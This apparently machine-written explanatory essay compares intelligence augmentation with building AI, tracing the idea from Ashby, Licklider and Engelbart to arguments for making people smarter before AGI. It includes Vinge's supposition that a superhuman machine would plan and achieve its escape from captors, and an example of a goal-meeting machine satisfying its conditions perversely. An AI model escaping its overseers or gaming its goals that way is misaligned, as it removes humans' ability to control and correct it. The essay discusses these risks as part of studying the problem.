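# Intelligence augmentation and artificial intelligence: what augmentation covers, how it differs from building AI, and how the two compare in speed

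## What intelligence augmentation means and how it differs from artificial intelligence

Intelligence augmentation (IA) is any deliberate means of raising people's ability to solve problems by thinking. Some writers call it intelligence amplification. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do the thinking themselves. Both names date from the mid-1950s. Both projects now use the same computers and often the same programs, which is one reason people confuse them.

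A small-town doctor has a patient who has had a fever for three weeks with no obvious cause, and the diagnosis could happen in three ways. In the first, the doctor has spent two extra years training in infectious disease, so she recognises the pattern from the patient's history and orders the one test that settles it. In the second, she has ordinary training and uses a clinical decision support system, a program that takes in symptoms and ranks possible diagnoses. The fourth diagnosis on the list reminds her that the patient keeps goats, and she orders the same test. In the third, the program reads the record, questions the patient, orders the test and prescribes the treatment, and the doctor hears about it afterwards. The patient recovers every time. Nobody would call the extra training AI, and few would say that the program in the third case had augmented the doctor. Most of the argument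 about where augmentation ends and AI begins concerns cases like the second.

The example also shows the difference between unaided ability, which is what a person can do without a tool, and assisted ability, which is what the same person can do with it. Claims about IA often conflate the two. Training raised the doctor's unaided ability, while the program raised only her assisted ability. If she stops practising diagnosis herself, her unaided ability may slowly decline.

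### From Ashby's amplifier to the present phrase

The phrase "intelligence amplification" goes back to W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. IEEE's *Intelligence Amplification*, a reference page from the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, traces it to 1956, when Ashby wrote of "amplifying intelligence" in a textbook. Ashby argued the case more fully in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He thought that civilisation had produced problems beyond anyone's understanding, and that looking for a Napoleon or an Archimedes would not help, because intelligence tests found few people with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200.

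The Romans were in the same position with heavy work. They could look for stronger slaves, or even breed them, and still get nowhere near the power that Watt's steam engine later provided. A workman of the 1950s had a thousand horsepower at his disposal and about a tenth of one horsepower in his own muscles, a ratio of ten thousand to one. An "intelligence-amplifier" with the same ratio, Ashby wrote, would let a brain-worker bring an IQ of a million to his problems. TIME's *Science* column explained the idea with a bulldozer, whose engine amplifies the muscle of the man at the controls.

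His method for building one rests on the claim that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many candidates. Candidates are easy to produce. The identity cos²x + sin²x = 1 is thirteen symbols long, and if each symbol could be any of fifty, there are about 2⁷³ possible strings of that length. Yet Ashby calculated that if the left and right turns of the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read as a binary code, they spell out the identity over a hundred thousand times a second. The hard part is picking it out from everything else. This selection can happen in two stages, as when a gardener chooses a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil without the gardener having to choose each one.

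Ashby measured selection in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices that it takes. A man who decides to ring Green rather than Brown, the only two plumbers he knows, makes a one-bit choice. His secretary, who finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, makes a choice of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits. One bit has brought about fifteen more. (Bits measure how many possibilities someone rules out, which is not the same as how hard the thinking was: finding a name in an alphabetical directory is easy, and choosing well between two plumbers may not be.)

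The machine that Ashby proposed works like the sieve. Its owner states the conditions that a solution has to meet, which in Ashby's example were fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and no family living on less than £500 a year. The machine is coupled to the economy and disturbs it at random until all the conditions hold. A small version, the homeostat, already existed. It had four interacting boxes and about 300,000 random settings, which it worked through until four needles settled at the centre. Its designer did not know in advance which settings would work.

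In present-day terms this is a design for AI, since a person supplies the goal and the machine does nearly all of the selecting. The introduction to a later reprint of Ashby's paper remarks that AI programs very commonly use the process he outlined. The entry *Intelligence Amplification* in Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, illustrates the term with a chess computer that comes to outplay its programmer. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, instead credit Ashby with the view that intelligence emerges between human and machine, rather than from a machine on its own. That reading is hard to reconcile with a device that, once built, acts "without further reference to the designer". A few years after Ashby's paper, J. C. R. Licklider's hopes for a partnership of brains and computers and Douglas Engelbart's programme for "augmenting human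 intellect" put the person at the centre of the idea.

### The narrow and the broad sense

In the narrow sense, IA is information technology that aids thought. IEEE uses the term this way. It calls the person the "cognitive agent", and the machine's job is to help her notice more, work out more and do more. Typical examples are decision support, information retrieval and the visualisation of complex data. Researchers in human-computer interaction, including Elmqvist and colleagues, use the term the same way and treat IA and AI as rival visions that computing has pursued since its beginnings. IEEE's *Intelligence Augmentation* extends the narrow sense to hardware such as head-mounted displays, wearable sensors and brain-computer interfaces (devices that read signals from the brain, write signals to it, or both).

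The broad sense also includes education and biotechnology, and has been in use for some thirty years. A web notebook titled *Intelligence augmentation* (1994) covers early schooling, Montessori teaching, machines in the style of Ashby, drugs (which "don't seem to work (yet)") and genetic tampering. On LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about advanced AI, the page for the tag *Intelligence Amplification* lists an article on gene editing in adults and another on using GPT-3, an early large language model, as an aid to thought. Vinge (1993), in *The coming technological Singularity*, avoids the ambiguity by listing intimate computer interfaces and biological improvement of the intellect as separate routes to superhuman intelligence.

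Some writers focus so heavily on biology that they leave out ordinary tools. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, a LessWrong post by the user TsviBT, is about large gains, and most of the approaches it covers modify a normal human brain. A commenter asks whether "give the human a calculator and a scratchpad" is excluded from the list, and points out that access to ChatGPT already makes more complicated programming projects possible. Whether such tools should count depends on what the augmentation is for. If the goal is to get more good software written, assisted ability matters and ChatGPT should count. But there is reason to care about unaided ability if the goal is for people to judge whether a machine's reasoning is sound when the only other judge is another machine.

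Taken broadly, IA has three families:

- Education and training change what a person knows and how she goes about thinking. Early schooling is one example and practised techniques for memorising are another.
- Biotechnology changes the brain, or the genes that build it. Examples are drugs that sharpen attention, and embryo selection, in which parents using in vitro fertilisation choose the embryo to implant by a genetic score.
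- Human-computer tools leave the brain as it is and change what it has to work with. A search engine belongs here, and so does the doctor's diagnostic program.

Brain implants belong partly to biotechnology and partly to the tools, since a surgeon has to put them in and a computer does some of the work. *Smart Policy*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), divides augmentation methods by how controversial they are. Education, mental techniques and external information technology are "conventional" and raise little controversy, while drugs, implants and direct brain-computer interfaces are "unconventional" and controversial. But familiarity is a poor guide to value, and *Smart Policy* asks readers to compare the costs and benefits of a cheap pill that safely enhances cognition with those of years of extra education. The comparison shows that both would be means to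 the same end, whether or not such a pill exists.

### Enhancing a person and handing her a tool

In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) define a human enhancement as a technological intervention that either improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond the normal or gives them a capability that normal humans lack. The definition excludes treatments that only restore health, but it allows for hybrids. For example, a brain-computer interface that lets a paralysed patient move a cursor by thought is therapy because it restores the use of a computer, but it also gives the patient an ability that healthy people lack.

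An enhancement in this sense has to change the person's own functioning, which a mere tool does not do. Erler and Müller give the example of a calculator, which helps someone get the right answer to a complex multiplication but does not make her better at mathematics, because it does the task for her. Many near-term uses of AI in decision-making resemble the calculator, so Erler and Müller introduce a wider category, "intellectual augmentation" (also abbreviated IA). It covers any technological improvement in decision-making or mental performance, whether or not the person's functioning changes and by whatever means the improvement is achieved. For example, it includes both an interface that boosts concentration by stimulating the brain and one that only sounds an alert when its wearer's mind wanders.

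The distinction matters because relying on a tool can weaken a person's own abilities. Erler and Müller discuss the worry that someone who regularly hands her moral or practical reasoning to an AI advisor will lose the ability to do it through lack of practice, so that augmentation becomes "a form of regression". They do not think this is always bad. In their example, Theodore wants a decent retirement but has no wish to learn to invest, and nobody would blame him for leaving his portfolio to a trusted advisor, human or artificial, and staying a poor investor. Moral choices seem different to them. If Theodore could defend a weighty decision only by repeating the device's rationale, he would have failed to develop an important part of himself. Whether this happens depends on the advisor's design and how he uses it. An advisor that questions him as Socrates would, instead of giving him a verdict,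 makes him practice his own reasoning.

One objection to this distinction comes from the extended mind thesis, which holds that an external object can become part of a person's mind if it plays the right role in her thinking. Erler and Müller report three conditions from Andy Clark, one of the philosophers who first proposed the thesis. The resource must be reliably available and typically used, its owner must endorse what it delivers more or less automatically, and the information must be easy to access when needed. Suppose that Theodore always carries his moral advisor on his phone, consults it regularly and never hesitates over its advice. On this thesis, the advisor is part of his mind and its ethical reasoning is also his, so there is no difference between improving Theodore and equipping him.

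Erler and Müller answer that the reply depends on the thesis, which is controversial. Automatic endorsement is one of the thesis's conditions, so a user who checks her chatbot's answers has a less extended mind than one who believes whatever appears on the screen, and it would be strange to call the believer more augmented. Defenders and critics of the thesis would expect the same performance from Theodore after his phone breaks, though a defender would say he has lost part of his mind and a critic that he has lost a gadget. Comparisons between people and machines depend on performance, and one can record it as unaided and assisted ability without settling where the mind stops.

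### Where augmentation ends and AI begins

The term AI has two meanings, which makes it harder to distinguish from IA. Erler and Müller separate AI as a research programme, which aims to create computer-based agents capable of complex behaviour and of reaching goals, from AI as a set of methods, such as machine learning and search. Only the research programme contrasts with IA. The methods can be used for either, and IEEE mentions a definition that treats augmented intelligence as part of AI. The techniques in a product therefore do not show whether it is IA or AI. It helps to ask who sets the goal, who does the decisive thinking, and what the person retains without the device.

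| Case | Who sets the goal | Who does the decisive thinking | What remains without the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | The user | Mostly the user, who frames the question and judges the results | Whatever she learned from the pages she read |
| Chatbot that drafts an essay | The user | The chatbot, unless she reworks the argument | The essay, and perhaps little of the skill |
| AI agent that works for days under a supervisor | The supervisor in outline, the agent in detail | Mostly the agent | The finished work, and the supervisor's ability to assess it |
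| Brain implant | The wearer | The wearer, if the implant steadies her attention; the computer, if it supplies answers | Roughly the ability she had before, barring harm from surgery or loss of practice |
| Emulated brain | The emulation | The emulation | Nothing, since the computer is all there is |

The search engine is the easy case, and counts as IA on every test. The others are harder, for different reasons.

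Asking who sets the goal does little to distinguish augmentation from AI, because humans set the goal for Ashby's machine and for almost any AI product on sale. The question starts to matter with an agent, a program that carries out a long task through many steps of its own choosing. A supervisor can set the overall goal by asking for a market study in one sentence. Over several days, the agent then decides which markets to cover, which sources to use and what to leave out, and each decision sets a smaller goal that nobody gave it. Ashby had noticed the same structure in ordinary firms, where directors appoint a personnel manager to choose staff. The firm hires better staff without the directors becoming better judges of applicants.

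The essay shows that the same chatbot can be IA or AI, depending on how people use it. A student who asks it for a draft, takes the draft apart, finds the weak premise and rebuilds the case has done the decisive thinking, unlike a classmate who only changes the font, and will probably argue better next time.

Assisted ability alone cannot distinguish augmentation from artificial intelligence. As the supervisor's agent improves, her assisted ability rises because they can finish larger projects together, but her share of the thinking falls. If she stops reading the agent's work and merely forwards it, her assisted ability on paper may be higher than ever, even though she now resembles the doctor who hears about the prescription afterwards. IEEE tries to separate augmentation from AI by assigning exhaustive search, storage and the tireless application of rules to machines, and ambiguous cases,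 context and value judgements to people. That division reflects what machines do badly at a given time, so it will change if they get better at the human share. People may still want to keep the value judgements for reasons other than competence.

An implant is harder to classify because it sits inside the skull. The same commenter on the *Overview* imagines a brain linked directly to a computer that can recall any fact and solve any mathematical problem, and thinks this would make us smarter. By Erler and Müller's reasoning, the implant is still a tool, like a calculator. The wearer gets the answer faster, but that doesn't show that she worked it out herself. An implant that stimulated the brain so that she concentrated better would be an enhancement in the full sense, though it might look the same on an X-ray.

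The tests don't work for brain emulation, in which a computer runs a detailed model of a particular brain, because they all assume that the person and the device are separate. The *Overview* notes that the other approaches start from a working human brain, whereas emulation has to produce one from nothing. It calls this a "0-to-1 move" and considers it more difficult, more speculative and riskier. Suppose a computer successfully ran the town doctor's brain. If the emulation is the doctor, she sets her own goals and does her own thinking, and this is an extreme kind of human augmentation. If it is a machine that resembles her, it is AI by an unusual route. Which description is right depends on personal identity, and facts about who set what goal will not settle it.

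### IQ and what it leaves out

People arguing about how far augmentation could go usually measure it in IQ points. An IQ score is a ranking. Test makers give a battery of problems to a large sample of people and scale the results so that the average is 100 and one standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, is 15 points. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people then score between 85 and 115. About one person in 44 reaches 130, two SDs above the mean, and about one in 30,000 reaches 160. A gain of 30 points would therefore move an average person past nearly 98 per cent of the population. Here, strong augmentation means gains of about 30 points or more, and weak augmentation means gains of a few points.

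Because IQ is a ranking, it is meaningless to say that a person with an IQ of 140 is twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. Ashby's IQ of a million has the same flaw, since it multiplies a rank. His observation that nobody scores above 200 also partly reflects the scale. On a true bell curve, only about one person in 76 billion would reach that score, and 76 billion is more than nine times the number of people alive, so the absence of such scores is weak evidence of a limit on what brains can do. Test makers also have too few people at the extremes to calibrate scores there, so an IQ of 200 or 250 is an extrapolation.

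IQ tests capture something relevant to IA. Ashby pointed out that their items require selection. In one, a child sees a model car, a dog and a shoe, the tester covers the dog, and the child has to find the right word among all the words she knows. The *Overview* calls IQ a very imperfect proxy for problem-solving ability, though a measurable and sufficient one. That seems about right for estimating the effects of genes or schooling across large groups, but IQ is a weaker guide to what any one person will achieve. The tests don't measure how much someone knows about protein folding, whether she will stay with a problem for six years, whether she picks problems worth solving, or whether she works well with colleagues. They also measure people without their tools, so a tool that doubled a scientist's output would not change her score. IQ points are therefore a much better measure of augmentation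 through education and biotechnology than through computers.

### General AI and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. It differs from systems that beat every human in one field, such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997. Erler and Müller cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the stage beyond AGI, superintelligence, which means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest.

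Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, intend. Ashby's economic machine shows why this is harder than giving an instruction. The machine would stop at any society that met its three conditions on unemployment, violent crime and family income, even one that met the crime condition by confining everybody to their homes, because no condition required that people be free to go out.

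## The view that computers should extend people rather than replace them

Around 1960, a scientist who wanted a computer's help usually had to specify the whole calculation beforehand, give it to a programmer and wait for a printout. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, and Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, thought computers should instead help people while they were still working out what the problem was.

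### Licklider's partnership

Licklider could find no time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to log what he did in his working hours. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he reported that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. For example, he once had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. He also admitted that he often chose problems by how much clerical work they would take, rather than by whether he was clever enough to solve them.

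Licklider logged only his own work, and he knew the sample was inadequate. Taken at face value, the log also implies a limit on how much time a machine could have saved him. If a machine had done all the preparation instantly, he could have spent a hundred hours thinking instead of fifteen, nearly seven times as many. To save him more time, the machine would also have had to do some of the thinking.

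Licklider wanted people to do most of the thinking. They would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and step in when something very unlikely happened. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, plot graphs and run simulations. It would also attempt some diagnosis and pattern-matching, in a "clearly secondary" role. All this had to happen at the speed of conversation. Licklider imagined a military commander who has to go through a programmer and gets a long printout of numbers the next week, after the battle is over. He therefore wanted computers that many users could share at once, and screens on which both the person and the machine could draw.

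He called the partnership symbiosis, comparing it to the relationship between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. He distinguished symbiosis from simple tools, which only extend an arm or an eye, and from the partly automated systems that were already spreading in the 1950s. Engineers had tried to automate these systems fully and failed, so the remaining operators were there "more to help than to be helped", doing whatever the machines could not.

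Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, partly to avoid arguing with AI enthusiasts. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis between people and computers and fifteen to use it, though Licklider added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history. His case for augmentation therefore allows for machines that can think, but it depends on people remaining better at their share of the work, and that share has already shrunk. For example, he expected people to remember that somebody had done relevant work in about 1947 and roughly which journals might have published it, a task that search engines now do.

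### Engelbart's system

Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a person and her equipment. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for her needs and find solutions. He doubted that native intelligence was what limited people. Someone from a society without cars has the same basic mental abilities as a commuter, but cannot drive through traffic or request a book from a library.

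Engelbart described four means of extending a person's abilities. Language supplies the concepts a person thinks with and the symbols attached to them. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Methodology covers the person's procedures and strategies, and training builds the skill to use the other three. Engelbart called the person and these four means together the H-LAM/T system, for a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained.

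A change in one part of this system can spread to the others. Engelbart imagined a typewriter, similar to a word processor, with a pen-like reader that could copy any line of an earlier draft into a new one. Its owner could write down her thoughts in any order and rearrange them later. Because rearranging was easy, she could keep more complicated notes, and better notes would let her take on more complicated arguments, even though the machine did none of the reasoning.

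Engelbart also tried making a tool worse. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. The writing was slower and less precise, it had to be larger if they hurried, and writing the passage twice tired an untrained hand and arm. He asked how a civilisation would have developed if every pencil had been like that. He thought commerce and government would have kept different records, and fewer people would have bothered with long calculations or careful written arguments. He meant the experiment to illustrate a hypothesis adapted from the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that a language limits its speakers' view of the world. Engelbart proposed that the physical means of handling symbols affect both language and thought. The effect on thought is plausible, but the experiment shows only that a clumsy tool slows down handwriting.

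He at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplification" because he was not trying to make anyone more intelligent, but later accepted it on the understanding that the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system. In the terms used earlier, he was aiming at assisted ability. His best-known illustration is an architect who designs a building on a screen with a computer "clerk". The clerk draws the hillside, stores the specifications and calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

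Engelbart planned to build such systems by pursuing the quickest gains first and using them to obtain the next ones. He recommended starting with computer programmers, since augmentation research needed a lot of programming. A small team would build tools for its own work, use them to build better tools, and only later adapt them for other professions. He also thought research would have to lead the market, because firms left alone would sell slightly better office equipment, customers would change their habits slightly, and demand for anything radical would grow slowly. A demonstration of much more effective work could make competitive people want radical systems sooner.

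### Tools that give people new concepts

In the 1960s, computers mostly did the clerical part of the work. Machine learning raised the possibility that they could also supply ideas, and Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, asked how a person might absorb those ideas. In what they call "cognitive outsourcing", a person asks a computer a question and gets an answer, such as the best move in a game of Go. In "cognitive transformation", the person uses the computer to acquire new concepts and operations to think with. Words, maps and algebra gave earlier generations new ways to think, as did Descartes's discovery in 1637 that algebra could describe geometry.

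Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. An image of one letter at 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts can produce the same letter from only 40 numbers, called latent variables. To represent "bold" in this form, the tool averages the latent variables of several bold fonts and subtracts the average for several ordinary fonts. If *z* stands for the 40 numbers of any font and *b* for this difference, then *z* + *ab* describes a bolder version of that font, where the number *a* controls how much bolder. Users can make their own controls in the same way, for example by dragging fonts with serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters) into one box and fonts without them into another.

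Thickening every line would eventually fill in the hole at the top of a capital A. The tool lowers the crossbar to keep the hole open, as professional designers do to keep letters legible. A beginner who plays with the control might notice this and start to think about enclosed space, or she might just use the font. Carter and Nielsen concede that the principle is only implicit in the model and that a better interface would make it explicit. The results were also crude, with rough edges, vanishing serifs and many capital Qs missing their tails. They report no test of whether users learned anything, and say that the long-term measure of success will be whether creators widely adopt such tools. Adoption alone would not distinguish transformation from outsourcing, since people also adopt tools that save them from having to think.

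Carter and Nielsen think cognitive transformation would be worth pursuing even if machines surpassed people at most or all cognitive tasks. People enjoy learning to play chess well even though computers play it better, and personal growth has value apart from what it produces. This reason for augmentation would still apply after Licklider's interval ended, but it doesn't give employers a reason to pay for augmentation.

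Pattie Maes, who heads the Fluid Interfaces group at the MIT Media Lab, has made a similar case for decades. *Rather than Simply Making Machines Smarter* (Sullivan) reports that she would prefer AI to be called IA, for "intelligence augmented". According to MIT, her group designs and tests systems that support memory, critical thinking, learning and health, often through phones and wearable devices. In an interview summarised by the MIT Media Lab, she warned that AI assistants may improve users' performance in the short term while weakening their critical thinking over time. Pat Pataranutaporn, who directs a research programme with her, told the podcast Thriving on Overload (2025) that technology should make people as well as machines smarter.

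Other researchers work on the same problem under the name "tools for thought", meaning systems or methods that extend, support or augment thinking. They held workshops in 2025 and 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025) asks how to protect thinking from the effects of automation, how AI might augment it as writing once did, and which theories and measures would help. Microsoft's *Tools for Thought* page for the 2026 workshop gives examples such as personalised tutoring and systems that provoke critical thinking. Measurement is a weakness in the programme, because it is harder for a chatbot's developer to show that users have become better at thinking about a subject than to show that they finish a report on it faster.

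### Who gains when machines imitate people

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson instead defends augmentation on grounds of power and wealth. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) calls a technology augmentation when it lets people do things they could not do before, and automation when it does what they already do. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. A machine that can do a worker's tasks can replace her, so she can no longer gain much by threatening to leave.

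Knowledge is central to Brynjolfsson's argument. An experienced engineer carries much of what she knows in her head, where her employer cannot take it or sell it. No one person can know enough to run a whole industry, so knowledge and the bargaining power it brings have stayed spread among many people. Once knowledge is in software, a company can own it, copy it and concentrate it. The owners gain income and then political influence. A government could still share out the proceeds of a fully automated economy, but people who contributed nothing to production would have little leverage if the owners later decided to stop sharing. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap because those without power have no way to improve their position.

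Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more wealth than automation does. If Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and repaired carts, and machines would have treated the sick by bloodletting. They would still have been far poorer and less healthy than people today, because most of the value created since then comes from new goods and services. Brynjolfsson adds that about 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

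The example shows that new products matter more than cheaper old ones, but it assumes that machines only copy existing work. If Daedalus's machines could also have invented antibiotics, automation would have made the Greeks healthier without augmenting anyone. The wealth argument therefore weakens as AI becomes more general, while the argument about power strengthens, because workers would lose their bargaining position in new occupations as well as old ones.

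### Why firms automate anyway

The main objection to this programme is commercial. Most buyers pay for finished work and care little about how much the worker understands. An insurer wants claims settled, and if software settles them well enough, the insurer has no obvious reason to buy a tool that makes claims handlers wiser.

Brynjolfsson accepts much of this. Labour is the largest item in almost every company's budget, and replacing one task at a time is easy to organise and measure. Cutting costs is often easier than finding new customers, and many investors like businesses that can grow without hiring. Researchers also have reason to imitate people, because a task that a human can do is known to be possible, which makes it a convenient project for a graduate student. He argues that an unregulated market will automate too much because firms don't pay for the harm that lost jobs do to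 families and communities.

A further difficulty is that augmenting individual workers protects workers as a group only if demand grows enough or the tool leads to new kinds of work. In his account of aviation, jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots. Suppose instead that an insurer gives its ten claims handlers a tool that makes each one 25 per cent faster. If the number of claims stays the same, eight handlers can do all the work, so the tool augments those eight and the other two lose their jobs.

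It is less clear whether automation has also drawn research away from augmentation. Carter and Nielsen say the two have often competed for funding and talented researchers. The interface designer Bret Victor, who read their draft, disagreed. In *Is this the civilization we really want?*, Victor (2017) allowed that they might have competed as guiding ideas but could not think offhand of researchers torn between them or of money diverted from one to the other. Brynjolfsson thinks the goal of "strong AI" attracted many of the best minds. None of them gives figures. The imbalance is easier to see in recent spending. The MIT Media Lab's summary of another Maes interview, *What humans get (and don't get) from AI*, contrasts the billions going into AGI with the lack of a similar commitment to projects on human memory, health or well-being.

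### Taxes, design and responsibility

One reply is to change the incentives. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025), a paper on AI and productivity, suggests tax breaks or research funding for AI that complements workers, such as a program that helps teachers adapt lessons to each pupil. But the same program can either help workers or replace them. A school might buy it to help its teachers and, two years later, double its class sizes and employ half as many teachers. The software and the invoice would be the same in both cases, so a tax office would have to examine how the school used the program. Cutting taxes on wages would avoid this problem, because it makes every worker cheaper relative to software, but it would not encourage better tools. Research funding looks more promising, since a funder can ask for evidence that users learn something before it pays for the next stage.

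Another reply is that developers can choose to build tools that question their users instead of answering for them. Brynjolfsson points out that imagination can also be profitable. Robot cashiers would have saved bookshops a little money, whereas Amazon reinvented the bookshop and gave customers far more choice, reviews and advice. But Amazon augmented its customers in this example, which gives cashiers little reason to feel reassured.

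A tool that changes how people think may also be hard to use at first. In 1948 the physicists Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman presented rival methods for the same calculations. Schwinger won immediate acclaim, while Feynman's diagrams mystified the audience, and physicists only later found them more powerful. Carter and Nielsen use this story to argue against interfaces that are merely easy to use. A company that chooses software after a week's trial would probably reject a tool that is as hard to grasp at first as Feynman's diagrams were. Designing such tools is therefore likely to help most where users can be patient and benefit from their own understanding, as students and scientists do.

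The last reply is that people must remain responsible for some tasks. Licklider's list of human duties is a useful starting point, especially judging results and handling rare events. He noted that the combined probability of many unlikely events is often too large to neglect. If a control room faces two hundred kinds of emergency, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance on a given day, its operators should expect an emergency about every five days. Machines may eventually handle these tasks better than people, but there would still be a reason to have a doctor answer for a prescription or an official for a refused benefit, because the person affected can question the doctor or official and a court can hold them to account.

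Requiring a human signature does not guarantee human judgement, however. Someone who approves three hundred decisions a day may read none of them, and someone who takes over only in emergencies gets little practice. The job has to include enough ordinary cases to maintain the reviewer's skills, and enough time to disagree with the machine. If the employer is liable when the reviewer approves a bad decision, the employer also has a commercial reason to buy tools that help reviewers spot bad decisions.

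## The view that people should be made smarter before AGI arrives

Licklider expected machines to take over most thinking eventually, and he mainly wanted to make good use of the years before that. Other writers think the takeover itself is the danger, and want augmentation to produce people who can handle it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Making AGI safe is very hard.
2. People as they are now are unlikely to manage it in the time available.
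3. Augmented people could manage it.
4. AGI will come late enough, or governments can delay it long enough, for those people to exist and do the work.

If all four are true, raising human intelligence should be among humanity's most urgent projects. The writers closest to this view mostly agree that the problem is hard, but they disagree about what augmented people would do and whether anyone can hold AGI back.

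### Vinge's easier road

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented AI and Intelligence Amplification (IA) as two routes to greater-than-human intelligence at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In the published version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. IA was his name for the approach through computer networks and interfaces, and he thought most people developing it didn't recognise it as such. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

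Vinge thought IA was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. An AI project has to work out what human intelligence is and then build a machine that has all of it, whereas IA starts with a person, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He proposed projects such as letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and building decision support systems in which the user and the system guide each other equally.

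Vernor Vinge had hoped that intelligence augmentation would be clearly safer than building AI, but concluded that he couldn't say it was. Augmenting individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", because humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, whereas a mind built from scratch might be kinder.

Vinge also thought nobody could stop the process. Every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a government banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first. He didn't expect anyone to keep a superhuman machine locked up, either. If it thought a million times faster than its captors, it would have about 19,000 years to plan its escape for every week that passed for them. So Vinge accepted that safety is very hard, but he doubted that augmented people would provide it and rejected the idea of a delay. Later writers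 turned his comparison of augmentation and AI into a plan to make people smarter first.

### Benson-Tilsen's target

The most ambitious version of the plan comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who posts on LessWrong as TsviBT. He spent seven years on AI safety at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Mother Jones (2026), he concluded that he was not smart enough to figure out how to keep AI from destroying humanity, and he doesn't think anybody is.

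In his 2024 post *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen set a target of many people with cognitive abilities 7 standard deviations above the mean, which would be an IQ of 205. He estimates that about one person in a trillion is this capable, so there is roughly a 1 in 100 chance that even one exists among the some eight billion people alive.

His reason is that navigating the arrival of AGI will probably require solving philosophical problems that today's population cannot solve in the few decades available. He says little about why the answer is 7 SDs and not 5. The choice seems to follow from the rarity figures. About one person in a billion is at 6 SDs, so a bell curve would already give the world about eight such people, and he believes that nobody alive is up to the task. He stops at 7 because changing the process that creates humans carries risks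 that grow with the size of the change.

The target IQ of 205 is imprecise because it is an extrapolation. It describes how far someone would have to push the genetic predictors of IQ, and nobody knows how much better at philosophy the resulting person would be. The claim that present people cannot solve the problem is hard to check. Researchers have failed so far, but for most of that time there were very few of them, and their failure is also what we would expect if the problem needed a thousand ordinary experts. The *Overview* opens with a summary table of augmentation methods, but Benson-Tilsen says several times that he made up the numbers in it, so it would be wrong to cite them as estimates.

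He thinks the method that will work is germline engineering, which means giving a future child a genome with many variants that favour intelligence. Its obvious drawback is the wait for the child to grow up. The *Overview* answers that "we probably have time", and that delaying AGI only helps if people have a way out to work on during the delay.

He expanded on this in *Attend the 2026 Reproductive Frontiers Summit, June 16–18, Berkeley* (2026), his announcement of a conference on reproductive technology. Because nobody knows when AGI will come, he wants a wide range of responses, including some that take decades to work. Even under a successful ban, academics could still make slow conceptual progress towards AGI under other names, so humanity would still need a long-term solution.

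He also addresses readers who expect AGI soon. If augmentation would make humanity safe in 45 years, and extra work could cut this to 40, the work would remove whatever danger falls in those five years. This is correct, but the benefit is small for anyone who expects AGI soon. If someone sees a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe in the next twenty years, and a 2 per cent chance in those five years, the work lowers the risk by at most two percentage points. The case therefore rests mainly on AGI being slow to arrive, or on somebody delaying it.

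### Why not start with small gains

A more cautious plan would develop weak methods first, since a gain of a few points should be easier than a gain of fifty, and then use the slightly smarter researchers to find something stronger. Benson-Tilsen has since argued against this plan. He calls a method weak if it adds less than 1 SD and strong if it adds more than 2.5 SDs, which is somewhat higher than the 30-point threshold for "strong" used here.

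Part of his case is arithmetic about the number of people with very high IQs. About 250,000 people worldwide have an IQ of 160 or more. If a random 10 per cent of people used a method that added half an SD, the number would rise to about 410,000. If only 1 per cent used a method that added 3 SDs, it would rise to about 13 million, because anyone in that group who started at 115 or above would reach at least 160. He estimates very roughly that a weak method needs a hundred times as many users as a strong one to have the same effect on the number of exceptional people.

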